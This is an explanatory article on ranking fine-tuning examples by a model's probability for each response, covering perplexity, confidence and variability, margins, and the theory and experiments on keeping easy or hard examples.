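# Splitting fine-tuning data by model confidence: learning difficulty, margins and overfitting

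## How a model's probability for a response becomes a difficulty score

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on a small, chosen dataset, after its initial training on a very large body of general text. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on a few thousand medical questions with answers that doctors wrote. Some examples help more than others, and training on all of them takes computing time, so researchers look for ways to choose which ones to keep. One method that needs little computation is to sort the examples by the probability that a model already gives to each answer. Examples with high-probability answers count as easy, and those with low-probability answers count as hard. The developer can then train on the easy examples, the hard ones or those in between.

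Researchers often call this probability the model's "confidence". It is the probability the model assigns to the response in the dataset, not a level of certainty stated in its output, such as "I am 90% sure". If a model puts nearly all its probability on another answer, its confidence in this sense is close to zero.

### From token probabilities to one number

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their textbook on language processing, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In practice, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In their example, a model given the text "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". After "all" is added, the model computes new probabilities, and "the" gets 0.77. The probability of the continuation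 "all the" is the product, 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

These probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside the network, often billions of them) so that the token that really comes next in a text gets a higher probability. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does the same with pairs of a prompt $x$ and a response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$. It lowers this loss:

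$$\text{loss}(x, y) = \log\frac{1}{p_\theta(y_1 \mid x)} + \log\frac{1}{p_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_{<2})} + \dots + \log\frac{1}{p_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_{<T})}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $y_{<t}$ is the response tokens before position $t$. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and the amount added grows as the probability falls toward 0. The sum usually excludes the prompt's tokens. *The RLHF Book* lists this "prompt masking" among the standard details of fine-tuning, because the model should learn to write responses, not queries.

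Fine-tuning raises the same probabilities that determine the difficulty score. If every token of a response already has a probability near 1, training on that response changes almost nothing.

Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole response, but that number is useless for comparing responses of different lengths. Take a response of 40 tokens, each with probability 0.9. Its probability is $0.9^{40}$, about 0.015. A response of four tokens, each with probability 0.5, comes out at 0.0625. The long response looks four times less likely, although every one of its tokens is far more predictable. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, deal with the same problem for whole test texts by taking the $N$th root of the probability of a text with $N$ tokens. Applied to a single response, in the form that Qin, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Cartographer*,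 use, this gives the **likelihood score**:

$$s = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right) = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)^{1/T}$$

The two forms are equal, but programs use the one with logarithms because a product of hundreds of numbers below 1 soon becomes too small for a computer to store. The score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities and lies between 0 and 1. In the example above, the long response scores 0.9 and the short one scores 0.5.

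For example, a four-token response with token probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9 has a product of 0.324, and its score is the fourth root of that, about 0.75. A second response, with probabilities 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.8, has a product of 0.016 and a score of about 0.36, compared with a plain average of 0.45. A single improbable token lowers the geometric mean more than it lowers the plain average. If the 0.1 had been 0.8, the second response would have scored 0.60. For short responses in particular, one improbable token can determine which group an example falls into.

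Many papers report **perplexity** instead, which is the likelihood score turned upside down:

$$\text{PPL} = \frac{1}{s} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

The two responses have perplexities of about 1.33 and 2.81. Jurafsky and Martin note that a language with only three words, all equally likely at every step, would have a perplexity of exactly 3. A perplexity of 2.81 therefore means that the response was, on average, about as hard to predict as a choice among slightly fewer than three equally likely tokens. Low perplexity means an expected response, and the two measures sort responses in opposite orders.

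The formula conditions each token's probability on the dataset's earlier tokens, even where the model would have written something else. Jurafsky and Martin compare training to a guessing game of the information theorist Claude Shannon, in which a player guesses a passage piece by piece and learns the right answer after every miss. The score works the same way. A model can score 0.9 on a long mathematical solution that it could not have produced by itself, because each prediction follows the correct earlier text even if the model would have made a mistake there.

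Researchers also choose which tokens to count. Qin and colleagues leave out the prompt and count the whole response. *PPL-Factory* (Zhang and Gross, 2026) scores running text in fixed blocks of 2,048 tokens, but for mathematics problems it scores the reasoning steps and the final answer separately, then combines them with half as much weight on the answer. Two researchers who both report "perplexity" may therefore have ranked the same dataset differently.

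### Confidence and variability

A single score is a snapshot. Fine-tuning usually makes several passes over the dataset, called epochs, and a developer can save a copy of the model, a checkpoint, after each one. If $s_i^{(e)}$ is the likelihood score of example $i$ at checkpoint $e$, and there are $E$ checkpoints, then **confidence** is the mean of the scores and **variability** is their standard deviation:

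$$C_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} s_i^{(e)}, \qquad V_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\left(s_i^{(e)} - C_i\right)^2}$$

*Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) introduced both measures for classifiers, using the probability of the correct label in place of $s$. Confidence lies between 0 and 1. Variability cannot exceed 0.5 and is much smaller in practice.

Here are three responses followed over three checkpoints:

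| Response | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Confidence | Variability | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.04 | easy |
| B | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.20 | ambiguous |
| C | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.01 | hard |

The model's probability for response A starts high and stays high. Its probability for response C starts low and barely changes over three epochs of training. Response B has middling confidence, but it is ambiguous because of its high variability. There is no natural threshold for "high" variability. The region an example falls in depends on the other examples in the dataset and on the model that did the scoring.

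The word "ambiguous" fits B badly. Swayamdipta and colleagues describe examples with high variability as ones on which the model is indecisive, but B's score rises steadily as fine-tuning teaches the model this response. The standard deviation ignores the order of the checkpoints, so fluctuating scores of 0.84, 0.36 and 0.60 would give the same 0.20. An ambiguous region can therefore contain both examples that the model learns steadily and examples that it learns and then forgets.

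Averaging over checkpoints also breaks the equivalence between likelihood and perplexity. B's perplexities at the three checkpoints are 2.78, 1.67 and 1.19, with a mean of 1.88. The reciprocal of that mean is 0.53, but B's mean likelihood is 0.60. Averaged perplexity gives more weight to checkpoints where the response was improbable, so the two averages can rank two examples in opposite orders.

### Three sources of the score and what they cost

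The scorer that needs the least computation is the model before fine-tuning, with its parameters frozen. Each example takes one forward pass, in which the text goes through the network once to produce the probabilities. Zhang and Gross compare this with the computation that other selection methods need. Methods that rank examples by their gradients (the change that training on an example would make to the parameters) also need a backward pass through the network. Influence methods, which estimate how much an example would alter the model's other predictions, also involve the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives. The frozen scorer can be a different model from the one being fine-tuned. Zhang and Gross point to earlier work on pretraining data in which a small model ranked the examples for larger ones.

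A frozen model gives only one score per example, so the standard deviation across checkpoints is always zero. This method can therefore separate likely responses from unlikely ones, but it cannot find the ambiguous region.

Checkpoints saved during fine-tuning supply both measures but require much more computation. As Swayamdipta and colleagues acknowledge, a developer must first fine-tune a model on the whole dataset. The developer must then run every example through every checkpoint. The method therefore doesn't avoid the computation of training on everything, but it still makes sense for a developer who wants a better model or who will train many times on the chosen subset.

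Another problem with checkpoints is that they have already trained on the examples they score. Fine-tuning raises the probability of each response in its training data, whatever the model learns about the task in general, so an example from that data will look easier than an equally difficult one from outside it.

Jurafsky and Martin warn that a test sentence gets an artificially high probability if it was also in the training set. A very small model they build shows the effect. It predicts each word from the one before it by counting word pairs in three short sentences, one of which is "I do not like green eggs and ham". In those sentences "not" always follows "do", "like" always follows "not", and so on, so nearly every probability in the sentence is 1. The sentence's likelihood score, counting the marker that ends it, is about 0.85. "I do not like green ham" is no harder, but its score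 is exactly 0 because "ham" never follows "green" in the three sentences. Large neural networks never give a probability of exactly zero and generalise far better, but they are biased in the same direction.

The bias grows as training goes on, and at some point it becomes **overfitting**, which is improvement on the training examples that does not carry over to new ones. Write $\mathcal{L}(e)$ for the average of $-\log s_i^{(e)}$ over a set of examples at checkpoint $e$. Compute it once for the training examples and once for a validation set, which is a set of similar examples that the training never touches. A model overfits between two checkpoints when

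$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(e+1) < \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(e) \quad \text{but} \quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(e+1) \geq \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(e)$$

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) illustrates this in experiments with 5,000 training examples on several models and tasks. Validation loss starts several times higher than the best value fine-tuning reaches, falls for about two epochs, and then rises again. A checkpoint from the fifth epoch would therefore make its own training examples look easier than they are, while its predictions on new examples were getting worse.

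Held-out scoring avoids this by using models that trained on a different part of the data. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) splits the dataset randomly into two halves, trains one model on each, and has each model score the half it did not train on. It does this three times with new random splits, which produces six models and three scores per example. An example's difficulty is the average of its three scores. The paper scores preference pairs (a prompt with two responses, one marked as better) by their loss, but the same scheme works for the likelihood of a single response. Held-out scoring takes the most compute of the three sources. Its six training runs on half the data process as many examples as three runs on all of it, in addition to the final training run.

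Gao and colleagues score only held-out examples so that the score reflects an example's difficulty and not when the model saw it in training. A random split does not guarantee this, because near-copies of a response can end up in different halves of the data, and the model then scores text almost identical to text it trained on.

A frozen model may already have seen some of the fine-tuning data, since its pretraining covered a large part of the public web and the fine-tuning set may come from the same places. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith, 2026) tests for this by giving a model the first 50 tokens of a sequence and checking whether it continues with the next 50 word for word. Some sequences in the paper's fine-tuning sets pass this test before any fine-tuning. A high score for such a sequence reflects earlier exposure to the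 text, so it doesn't show that the sequence is easy. Borkar and colleagues remove these sequences in their main experiments. Most studies that sort data by perplexity would need a similar check before anyone could treat their top-ranked examples as easy.

### Ways of splitting the dataset

Once every example has a score, the developer must decide where to split the data. The simplest split is at the median, which gives an easy half and a hard half. Swayamdipta and colleagues mostly train on the top or bottom 33% of the dataset, ranked by confidence or by variability. They also vary the share of the dataset that they keep, from 50% down to 1%.

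Zhang and Gross compare four rules for selecting examples. Suppose the dataset has 10,000 examples and the budget is 10%. The "easy" rule keeps the 1,000 examples with the lowest perplexity, the "hard" rule keeps the 1,000 with the highest, and the "middle" rule keeps the 1,000 closest to the median. The last rule, for running text, discards the easiest tenth and the hardest fifth, then draws 1,000 at random from the remaining 7,000. The random draw is meant to add variety, because 1,000 examples from one narrow stretch of the ranking may all resemble each other.

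Another option is to keep every response with a likelihood score above a fixed threshold, such as 0.5, but the amount of data kept depends on the scorer. A stronger model gives higher probabilities to almost everything, so more responses pass. Jurafsky and Martin add that perplexities from two models are comparable only if the models share a token vocabulary. Gao and colleagues instead set their threshold at a percentile, because the scale and spread of losses differ between models. They keep the easiest 50% of one dataset and the easiest 60% of another.

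The size of the budget affects what a comparison can show. With a 50% budget, the middle half of a ranking shares half of its examples with the easy half and the other half with the hard half, so a comparison of the middle and easy halves partly compares the same data. With a 10% budget, the three groups don't overlap. A model trained on the easy third may also do worse than one trained on everything only because it had less data. The fair comparison is with a random third, which is why Swayamdipta and colleagues and Zhang and Gross both include random subsets of the same size.

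All this leaves two questions open. Does the score measure difficulty? And does the choice of subset change the trained model?

A response's probability depends on many things besides difficulty. If a prompt asks for the capital of France, the response "Paris" will score high, while "Why, Paris, as any schoolchild could tell you" will score much lower, though it takes no more knowledge to write. A low score can also come from a wrong answer in the dataset, and a high one from boilerplate that appeared often in the model's training data. If the score mostly reflects style or familiarity, "easy" and "hard" are the wrong names for the groups it produces.

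The second question can have a clear answer even if the first does not, and that answer may depend on dataset size. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that removing hard examples helps when there is little training data and removing easy ones helps when there is a lot. That study measures difficulty by the length of the worked solution and by how often a strong model solves the problem in 32 attempts, so its result may not apply to a ranking by likelihood. Still, it makes a single rule such as "always train on the hard examples" seem unlikely to hold.

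## Theory: what confidence says about margin and distance to the boundary

For a linear classifier with two classes, the probability of the correct answer determines how far an example lies from the point where the classifier's choice flips. Such a classifier multiplies each number in the input $x$ by a weight, adds the products and a constant $b$, and picks a class by the sign of the total. Let $w$ be the list of weights, and let $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ depending on which class is correct. The **margin** $m$ of an example, and the probability $p$ that the classifier gives to the correct class, are

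$$m = y\,(w \cdot x + b), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A positive margin means that the classifier picks the right class. Inputs with a margin of 0, where $p = 0.5$, form the **decision boundary**. The shortest route from an example to the boundary runs along the direction of $w$, and each unit of movement in that direction changes the margin by $\lVert w \rVert$, the length (or norm) of the weight vector. The distance is therefore

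$$d = \frac{m}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

With a weight norm of 2, the numbers come out like this:

| Probability $p$ | Margin | Distance | $1-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.30 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | −2.20 | −1.10 | 0.90 |

As the last row shows, an example with $p = 0.1$ is as far from the boundary as one with $p = 0.9$, but on the wrong side. Low-confidence examples therefore include both those near the boundary and those far on the wrong side, which are often mislabeled.

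Some selection rules depend only on closeness to the boundary, not on the label. *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) describes one that keeps an example with a probability proportional to $[p(1-p)]^\omega$. With $\omega = 1$, the weights are 0.24 for $p = 0.6$ and 0.09 for both $p = 0.9$ and $p = 0.1$, whereas a ranking by confidence would put the example with $p = 0.1$ last. A negative $\omega$ favours easy examples, and $\omega = 0$ gives a random sample.

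### Why improbable examples drive the updates

In terms of the margin, the training loss $\log(1/p)$ is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$. Its derivative with respect to the margin is $-(1-p)$, so the gradient with respect to the weights is

$$\nabla_w \log\frac{1}{p} = -(1-p)\,y\,x$$

A gradient descent step moves the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient, by an amount proportional to $1-p$. If two inputs have the same norm, one with $p = 0.6$ moves the weights four times as far as one with $p = 0.9$, and forty times as far as one with $p = 0.99$.

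The derivative of the loss with respect to the correct token's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) is also $-(1-p)$, so the same factor appears at every token of a language model's response. For the two four-token responses in the previous section, the factors add up to 0.9 for the more likely response and 2.2 for the less likely one, and 0.9 of that 2.2 comes from the single token at 0.1. Backpropagation then multiplies each factor by the gradient of the logit with respect to the network's weights, so these sums are only a rough guide to the size of the update.

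The largest factors belong to examples whose labels the model confidently contradicts. Those labels may be wrong, so a large update is not necessarily useful.

### Where the link weakens

With more than two classes, confidence alone does not determine the margin, which is the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest logit among the others. This gap equals $\log(p/p_{\text{rival}})$, where $p$ is the correct class's probability and $p_{\text{rival}}$ is that of its strongest rival. If the correct class has a probability of 0.3 and one rival has 0.6, the margin is −0.69 and the classifier gets the example wrong. If seven rivals have 0.1 each instead, the margin is +1.10 and the classifier gets it right. Since no rival can have a probability above $1-p$, the two-class formula $\log(p/(1-p))$ gives only a lower bound on the margin. The margin can be far above this bound for a language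 model, which chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

Deep networks weaken the link between margin and distance too. In a linear classifier the margin changes at the same rate everywhere. In a deep network the rate depends on where the input is, so the best simple estimate uses the gradient of the margin at that input:

$$d \approx \frac{m(x)}{\lVert \nabla_x m(x) \rVert}$$

If we treat the margin as linear near $x$, the distance to the boundary is approximately the margin divided by the norm of its gradient. An example with $p = 0.9$ has a margin of 2.20, so if the gradient norm there is 4, its distance is about 0.55. An example with $p = 0.75$ has a margin of 1.10, and with a gradient norm of 1 its distance is also about 1.10. The more confident example is closer to the boundary, so ranking by confidence and ranking by distance would put these two in opposite orders.

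The estimate fails when the slope changes on the way to the boundary. The DeepFool algorithm deals with this by taking a step, measuring the gradient again and repeating until the predicted class changes. It works for images, whose pixel values can change by small amounts. Tokens are discrete, so the nearest equivalent for text is to move a token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it inside the model), and the point where the output changes may not correspond to any text.

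Another problem is that confidence depends on the scale of the weights. Doubling all the weights and the constant of a two-class linear classifier doubles every margin, so an example at $p = 0.9$ goes to 0.988 and one at 0.6 goes to 0.69. The norm of the weights also doubles, so the boundary and every example's distance to it stay the same. Rescaling therefore changes the confidence of every example off the boundary without changing any prediction.

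Multiplying all logits by the same positive factor preserves the ranking of examples by confidence when there are two classes, but can change it when there are more. Suppose that on example A the model assigns probability 0.50 to the correct class and 0.50 to one rival, while on example B it assigns 0.48 to the correct class and 0.13 to each of four rivals. The model is slightly more confident on A. Doubling the logits leaves A at 0.50 and raises B to 0.77. This matters when comparing confidence across checkpoints, because weights tend to grow during training and part of a rise in confidence may come from the change of scale.

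### What long training does to margins

The growth of the weights has a precise description in the linear case. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied gradient descent on data that some linear classifier without a constant can separate perfectly. On such data the loss has no minimum at any finite weights: once every example is on the right side, longer weights always lower the loss further. Soudry and colleagues proved that after $t$ steps the weights are

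$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat{w} = \arg\min_w \lVert w \rVert^2 \ \text{ such that } \ y_n\,w \cdot x_n \geq 1 \text{ for every } n$$

The remainder $\rho(t)$ grows so slowly that it becomes negligible. The vector $\hat{w}$ is the **maximum-margin** solution, whose boundary leaves the widest possible gap to the nearest training examples, even though the loss has no term that explicitly rewards a wide gap.

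The factor $1-p$ explains why this happens. Suppose two correctly classified examples have margins of 1 and 2. Their factors are 0.27 and 0.12, so both contribute to the update. If the weights grow fivefold in the same direction, the margins become 5 and 10, and the factors fall to about 0.0067 and 0.00005. The nearer example now has a factor roughly 150 times as large. As training goes on, the nearest examples (the support vectors) supply almost the whole gradient and determine where the boundary settles. Deleting all the other examples would leave $\hat{w}$ unchanged, which is the best theoretical argument for keeping hard examples and discarding easy ones.

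The boundary settles very slowly, though. The loss falls in proportion to $1/t$, but the gap between the directions of $w(t)$ and $\hat{w}$ typically shrinks only in proportion to $1/\log t$. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the loss drops about a thousandfold while the gap in direction only halves. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as growth in the norm of $w(t)$ with a slow rotation toward the maximum-margin direction.

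Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. Between epoch 50 and epoch 4,000, the norm of the last layer's weights grew from 13.6 to 27.5. The error rate on validation images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. Growing weights make wrong predictions more confident as well as correct ones. A misclassified example with a margin of −1 has a loss of 1.31, which rises to 2.13 when the weights double. By the loss criterion in the previous section, this network overfits throughout, even though its predictions on new images improve. The rise in loss is harmful for a language model that samples its output, because the probabilities determine what it writes.

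Much of this may not apply to fine-tuning. Soudry and colleagues proved the result for deep networks only in special cases, such as training a single layer once the pattern of active units has stopped changing. *Position* (2026) credits Lyu and Li with extending it in 2020 to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. It also credits them with experiments on small image datasets in which normalized margins kept growing late in training. In Soudry and colleagues' own test, Adam, which most language model training uses in some form, didn't converge to the same maximum-margin solution. Fine-tuning also usually lasts only a few epochs, far short of the limit the theorem describes. The $1-p$ factor does carry over, since it applies from the first step.

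### Averaging the margin over training

Pleiss and his co-authors used the path of the margin during training to find mislabelled data. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, define the **area under the margin** (AUM) as the average over $T$ epochs of the gap between the logit $z_y$ of the assigned label and the highest other logit:

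$$\text{AUM}(x, y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(z_y^{(t)}(x) - \max_{i \neq y} z_i^{(t)}(x)\right)$$

This measure uses raw logits and compares the label with one other class, whereas confidence is the average probability of the correct label. *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise* (2024) presents the two formulas as alternative ways to find noisy labels, and averages over the model's trees instead of epochs.

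Comparing the labelled class's logit with the largest other logit helps separate mislabelled examples from hard ones. Suppose a photograph of a bird is labelled "dog". Its own gradient raises its "dog" logit, but the correctly labelled birds in the dataset raise the "bird" logit for every image that looks like a bird, including this one. The "bird" logit stays well above the "dog" logit for most of training, so the average margin is strongly negative. A correctly labelled photograph of a rare dog breed is also slow to learn, but no large group of images pulls it toward one particular wrong class, so its margin ends up positive.

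The AUM cutoff for finding mislabelled images depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels corrupted, AUM values ran from about −4 to 2, and most of the negative ones belonged to mislabelled images. On CIFAR-100, they ran from −7 to 5, and up to 40% of the correctly labelled images were below zero. To set the cutoff, Pleiss and colleagues move a random share of the examples into an extra class, where every label is wrong by construction, and train until just before the first cut in the learning rate. They then discard any other example whose AUM is no higher than the 99th percentile of the planted ones. A second run with different planted examples checks those planted in the first. The two partial runs take about as much computation as one ordinary training run.

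With 40% label noise on CIFAR-10, standard training gave a test error of 43.3%. Removing the flagged examples before training cut the error to 12.5%, and training only on the correctly labelled images cut it to 9.7%. The gains were much smaller on datasets with no added noise. For example, removing 13% of CIFAR-100 lowered the error by 1.2 percentage points. This evidence comes from classifiers with a fixed list of labels, but it suggests that a low average probability is a poor reason to call an example "hard" without first checking whether one other label dominates.

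### Easy or hard: the perceptron theory

If only the nearest examples fix the final boundary, a developer might expect to do best by always keeping those. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, showed that this fails when data are scarce. They analysed the perceptron, a linear classifier with no added constant, in a setting where the true boundary is available for comparison. A "teacher" perceptron with fixed weights $T$ labels $P$ random inputs, each a list of $N$ independent draws from a normal distribution. The procedure then has four steps:

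1. Train a probe perceptron on all $P$ examples for a few epochs, which gives weights $J_{\text{probe}}$.
2. Compute each example's margin under the probe, $m = J_{\text{probe}} \cdot (y\,x)$.
3. Keep a fraction $f$ of the examples, either those with the smallest margins (hard) or those with the largest (easy).
4. Train a new "student" perceptron from scratch on the kept examples until it finishes learning.

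For the last step, the theory assumes the student is the maximum-margin solution, which gradient descent converges to on separable data. The student's test error is the angle between its weights and the teacher's, divided by 180°, so a student at an angle of 18° misclassifies 10% of new inputs. Whether data is scarce or plentiful depends on the ratio of examples to weights, which is $\alpha_{\text{tot}} = P/N$ before selection and $\alpha_{\text{prune}} = f\,\alpha_{\text{tot}}$ after it.

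Suppose first that the probe matches the teacher exactly, so that the margins are the true ones. When $\alpha_{\text{tot}}$ is small, keeping the easiest examples does better than keeping a random subset of the same size, and keeping the hardest does worse. When $\alpha_{\text{tot}}$ is large, keeping the hardest does best by far.

For example, suppose each input has 200 numbers and the developer keeps 100 examples from a pool of 1,000. An input's label depends only on its component along the teacher's direction. The absolute size of this component averages about 2.06 among the easiest 100 examples, 0.80 in a random 100 and 0.06 among the hardest 100. The other 199 directions are irrelevant to the label and contribute a combined length of about 14 to every input. The simplest possible student multiplies each input by its label and averages the results, which gives the same direction as the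 first gradient step from zero weights, when every $p$ is 0.5. Averaging over 100 examples shrinks the irrelevant part to about 1.4 and leaves the relevant part unchanged. The student ends up 34° from the teacher with the easy examples, 61° with the random ones and 87° with the hard ones, giving test errors of 19%, 34% and 49%. The hard examples are almost useless to this student because their relevant component is so small compared with the irrelevant part that remains. A maximum-margin student makes better use of its data, but with 100 examples and 200 weights it can also separate the hard examples along directions that have little to do with the teacher. Sorscher and colleagues call this overfitting.

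With plentiful data, the student learns roughly the right direction anyway. Once it is within 18° of the teacher, it classifies at least nine out of ten random inputs correctly, so most new examples teach it very little. The examples it gets wrong lie in the wedge between its own boundary and the teacher's. Examples close to the teacher's boundary are far more likely to fall into that wedge, and each one that does rules out some of the directions the teacher could still have.

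This also changes how fast the error falls. With random selection, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\alpha_{\text{prune}}$, so halving it takes twice as many examples. Keeping a fixed fraction of the hardest examples makes the error fall exponentially at first, but it then goes back to falling at the slower rate. To maintain the exponential rate, the developer has to keep a smaller fraction as the pool grows.

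Sorscher and colleagues found the same switch in a neural network trained on CIFAR-10. They ranked the images by EL2N score, which is the Euclidean distance between the model's class probabilities and a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, averaged over several models early in training. With two classes, this distance is $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct class, so ranking by EL2N is equivalent to ranking by confidence in the correct class. In a fine-tuning test, a vision model pretrained on a much larger image collection did as well when fine-tuned on a selected 10% of CIFAR-10 as when fine-tuned on all of it.

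That last result makes the number of examples per weight an awkward guide for fine-tuning. By that measure, a model with billions of weights and a few thousand examples is always short of data, so the theory would always favour easy examples. But pretraining has already largely found the rough direction, so how much is left to learn probably matters more than the number of weights, though it is much harder to measure. In the language model experiments covered later, the best subset changes with the selection budget.

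### Bad rankings and bad labels

A real probe's weights are at an angle to the teacher's, so the examples nearest its boundary may be some way from the true one. Sorscher and colleagues found that this limits how much selection is useful. With a probe 10° off, keeping less than 24% of a very large pool brings no further gain, and with one 20° off the limit is 46%. A probe 10° off still classifies about 94% of inputs correctly, so even an accurate probe can support much less aggressive selection than a perfect one would in theory.

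The theory also ignores the cost of labeling examples to train the probe. *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning* (Cui and Lu, 2026) includes this cost by assuming the developer can pay to label only part of the pool. The developer first labels some randomly chosen examples to train the probe, then uses the probe's margins to decide which others to label. The final classifier trains on both groups. A tiny probe set gives bad margins, while a large one leaves little money for labeling the examples the margins pick out, so the test error is lowest somewhere in between. Cui and Lu found the same trade-off in chest X-rays for pneumonia. The analysis suits projects that must pay people to write responses. Where the responses already exist, training the probe takes only computing time.

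Wrong labels are a bigger problem for the argument for hard examples. In Sorscher and colleagues' setting, the teacher labels every example correctly. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) allows the labeler to be wrong. It also studies a linear classifier, with squared loss, and separates the quality of the labels from the quality of the model that ranks the examples. It proves that, for a fixed number of kept examples and a very large pool, hard examples are best if both the labels and the ranking are excellent, while easy examples are best if the ranking is excellent but the labels are poor. Poor labels are wrong mostly near the boundary, where a small error in the labeler's direction is enough to flip them.

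The best subset of a given size may still give higher error than the full dataset. Dohmatob and colleagues simulated small and large datasets with good and poor labels, and compared keeping hard examples with random selection at every subset size. In three of the four cases, keeping all the data gave the lowest error. Discarding examples helped only when the dataset was large and the labels were good. On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs, they used a model to label and rank the images. Keeping easy examples worked better when that model had trained on 160,000 images, and keeping hard ones worked better when it had trained on all 1.2 million.

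Dohmatob and colleagues also apply the theory to language models, but less convincingly, because the results they collect are compatible with it without testing it. A 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 1,000 selected solutions solved 56.7% of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, against 53.3% after training on the pool of 59,000 from which those solutions came. On the hardest AIME questions more data helped, and the share solved rose from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 64.9% with a million. Dohmatob and colleagues explain the contrast by treating the base model as the source of the labels, strong on average questions and weak on hard ones. But as they note, a different and stronger model wrote the solutions in such datasets. The datasets also differ in origin, not only in size, and a set of 114,000 examples did worse on the hard questions than one of 10,000.

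Experiments on ordinary classifiers show that keeping the hardest examples can fail badly. Freese and Theunissen (2026), in *Data Pruning*, ranked examples by EL2N and by how often the model forgot them during training, then discarded the easiest first. On clean data, they could remove about 40% of their CIFAR-10 training set with almost no loss in accuracy, but the gain over random removal was only about two percentage points. With only a tiny share of the data left, random selection beat both scores. Under heavy label noise, accuracy collapsed as they discarded easy examples, because the corrupted ones ranked as hard and stayed in. Discarding the hardest examples first fixed this. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the reversed EL2N ranking did about as well as deliberately removing the corrupted labels.

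Adversarial training creates a similar problem even when every original label is correct. It shifts each input slightly in the direction that raises the loss, so that the model learns to resist such changes. In *PUMA*, Maroto and Frossard (2024) repeated the perceptron experiment with shifts of up to $\varepsilon$ in each of the 200 input numbers. An example closer to the teacher's boundary than $\varepsilon$ can cross it, which makes its label wrong. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, about 0.8% of random examples are at risk, compared with 8% of the hardest tenth, which are the examples closest to the boundary. At this strength, keeping only hard examples did worse than using all the data as the dataset grew. When Maroto and Frossard also removed every example with a margin below $\varepsilon$, the exponential improvement returned.

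In theory, there is a case for training on the middle of the ranking, meaning examples near the boundary but not so near that their labels are unreliable. This was harder to apply to real images, where the true boundary is unknown. Maroto and Frossard trained on CIFAR-10 plus a million generated images and cut both ends of the ranking, which gave 87.1% accuracy, against 87.6% for removing a random 22%. Their final method estimates each image's distance to the boundary with DeepFool, removes the farthest images, and shifts the nearest by no more than their estimated distance. Accuracy rose from 87.9% without these steps to 91.4%, while accuracy on attacked images stayed near 58.5%. Most of the gain came from the smaller shifts, not from the selection. When only the selection step was changed, choosing images by DeepFool distance and by how often the model misclassified them during training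 both gave 90.7% accuracy, so in that experiment at least, a training-dynamics score could stand in for distance.

### Free text has no single boundary

All of these results assume a limited set of possible answers, one of them correct. A language model's choice of the next token fits this assumption, with the vocabulary as the set of answers. A 200-token response therefore involves 200 classifications, each with its own margin and each dependent on the tokens before it. The response as a whole has no single decision boundary, because the alternative to it is every other text the model could write.

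A developer could define a margin as the gap in log-probability between the dataset's response and the likeliest different response. Finding that alternative means searching an enormous number of texts, and it may just be a rewording, such as "It's Paris" where the dataset has "Paris". An input on the boundary between those two isn't difficult in any useful sense.

The likelihood score avoids the search for the best rival by ignoring the rivals altogether, which makes it a weak measure of difficulty. Suppose a model asked to name a cat spreads its probability evenly over 100 good names, so the name in the dataset gets 0.01. Asked for the capital of Australia, the same model gives 0.95 to "Sydney" and 0.01 to "Canberra". If each answer is one token, the two examples have the same likelihood score. In the first, the margin over the best rival is 0 and the model has nothing to learn. In the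 second, the margin is $\log(0.01/0.95)$, about −4.55, and the model is wrong. The gradient on the correct token's logit is $-0.99$ in both cases, so fine-tuning pushes just as hard toward one arbitrary cat name as toward the right capital.

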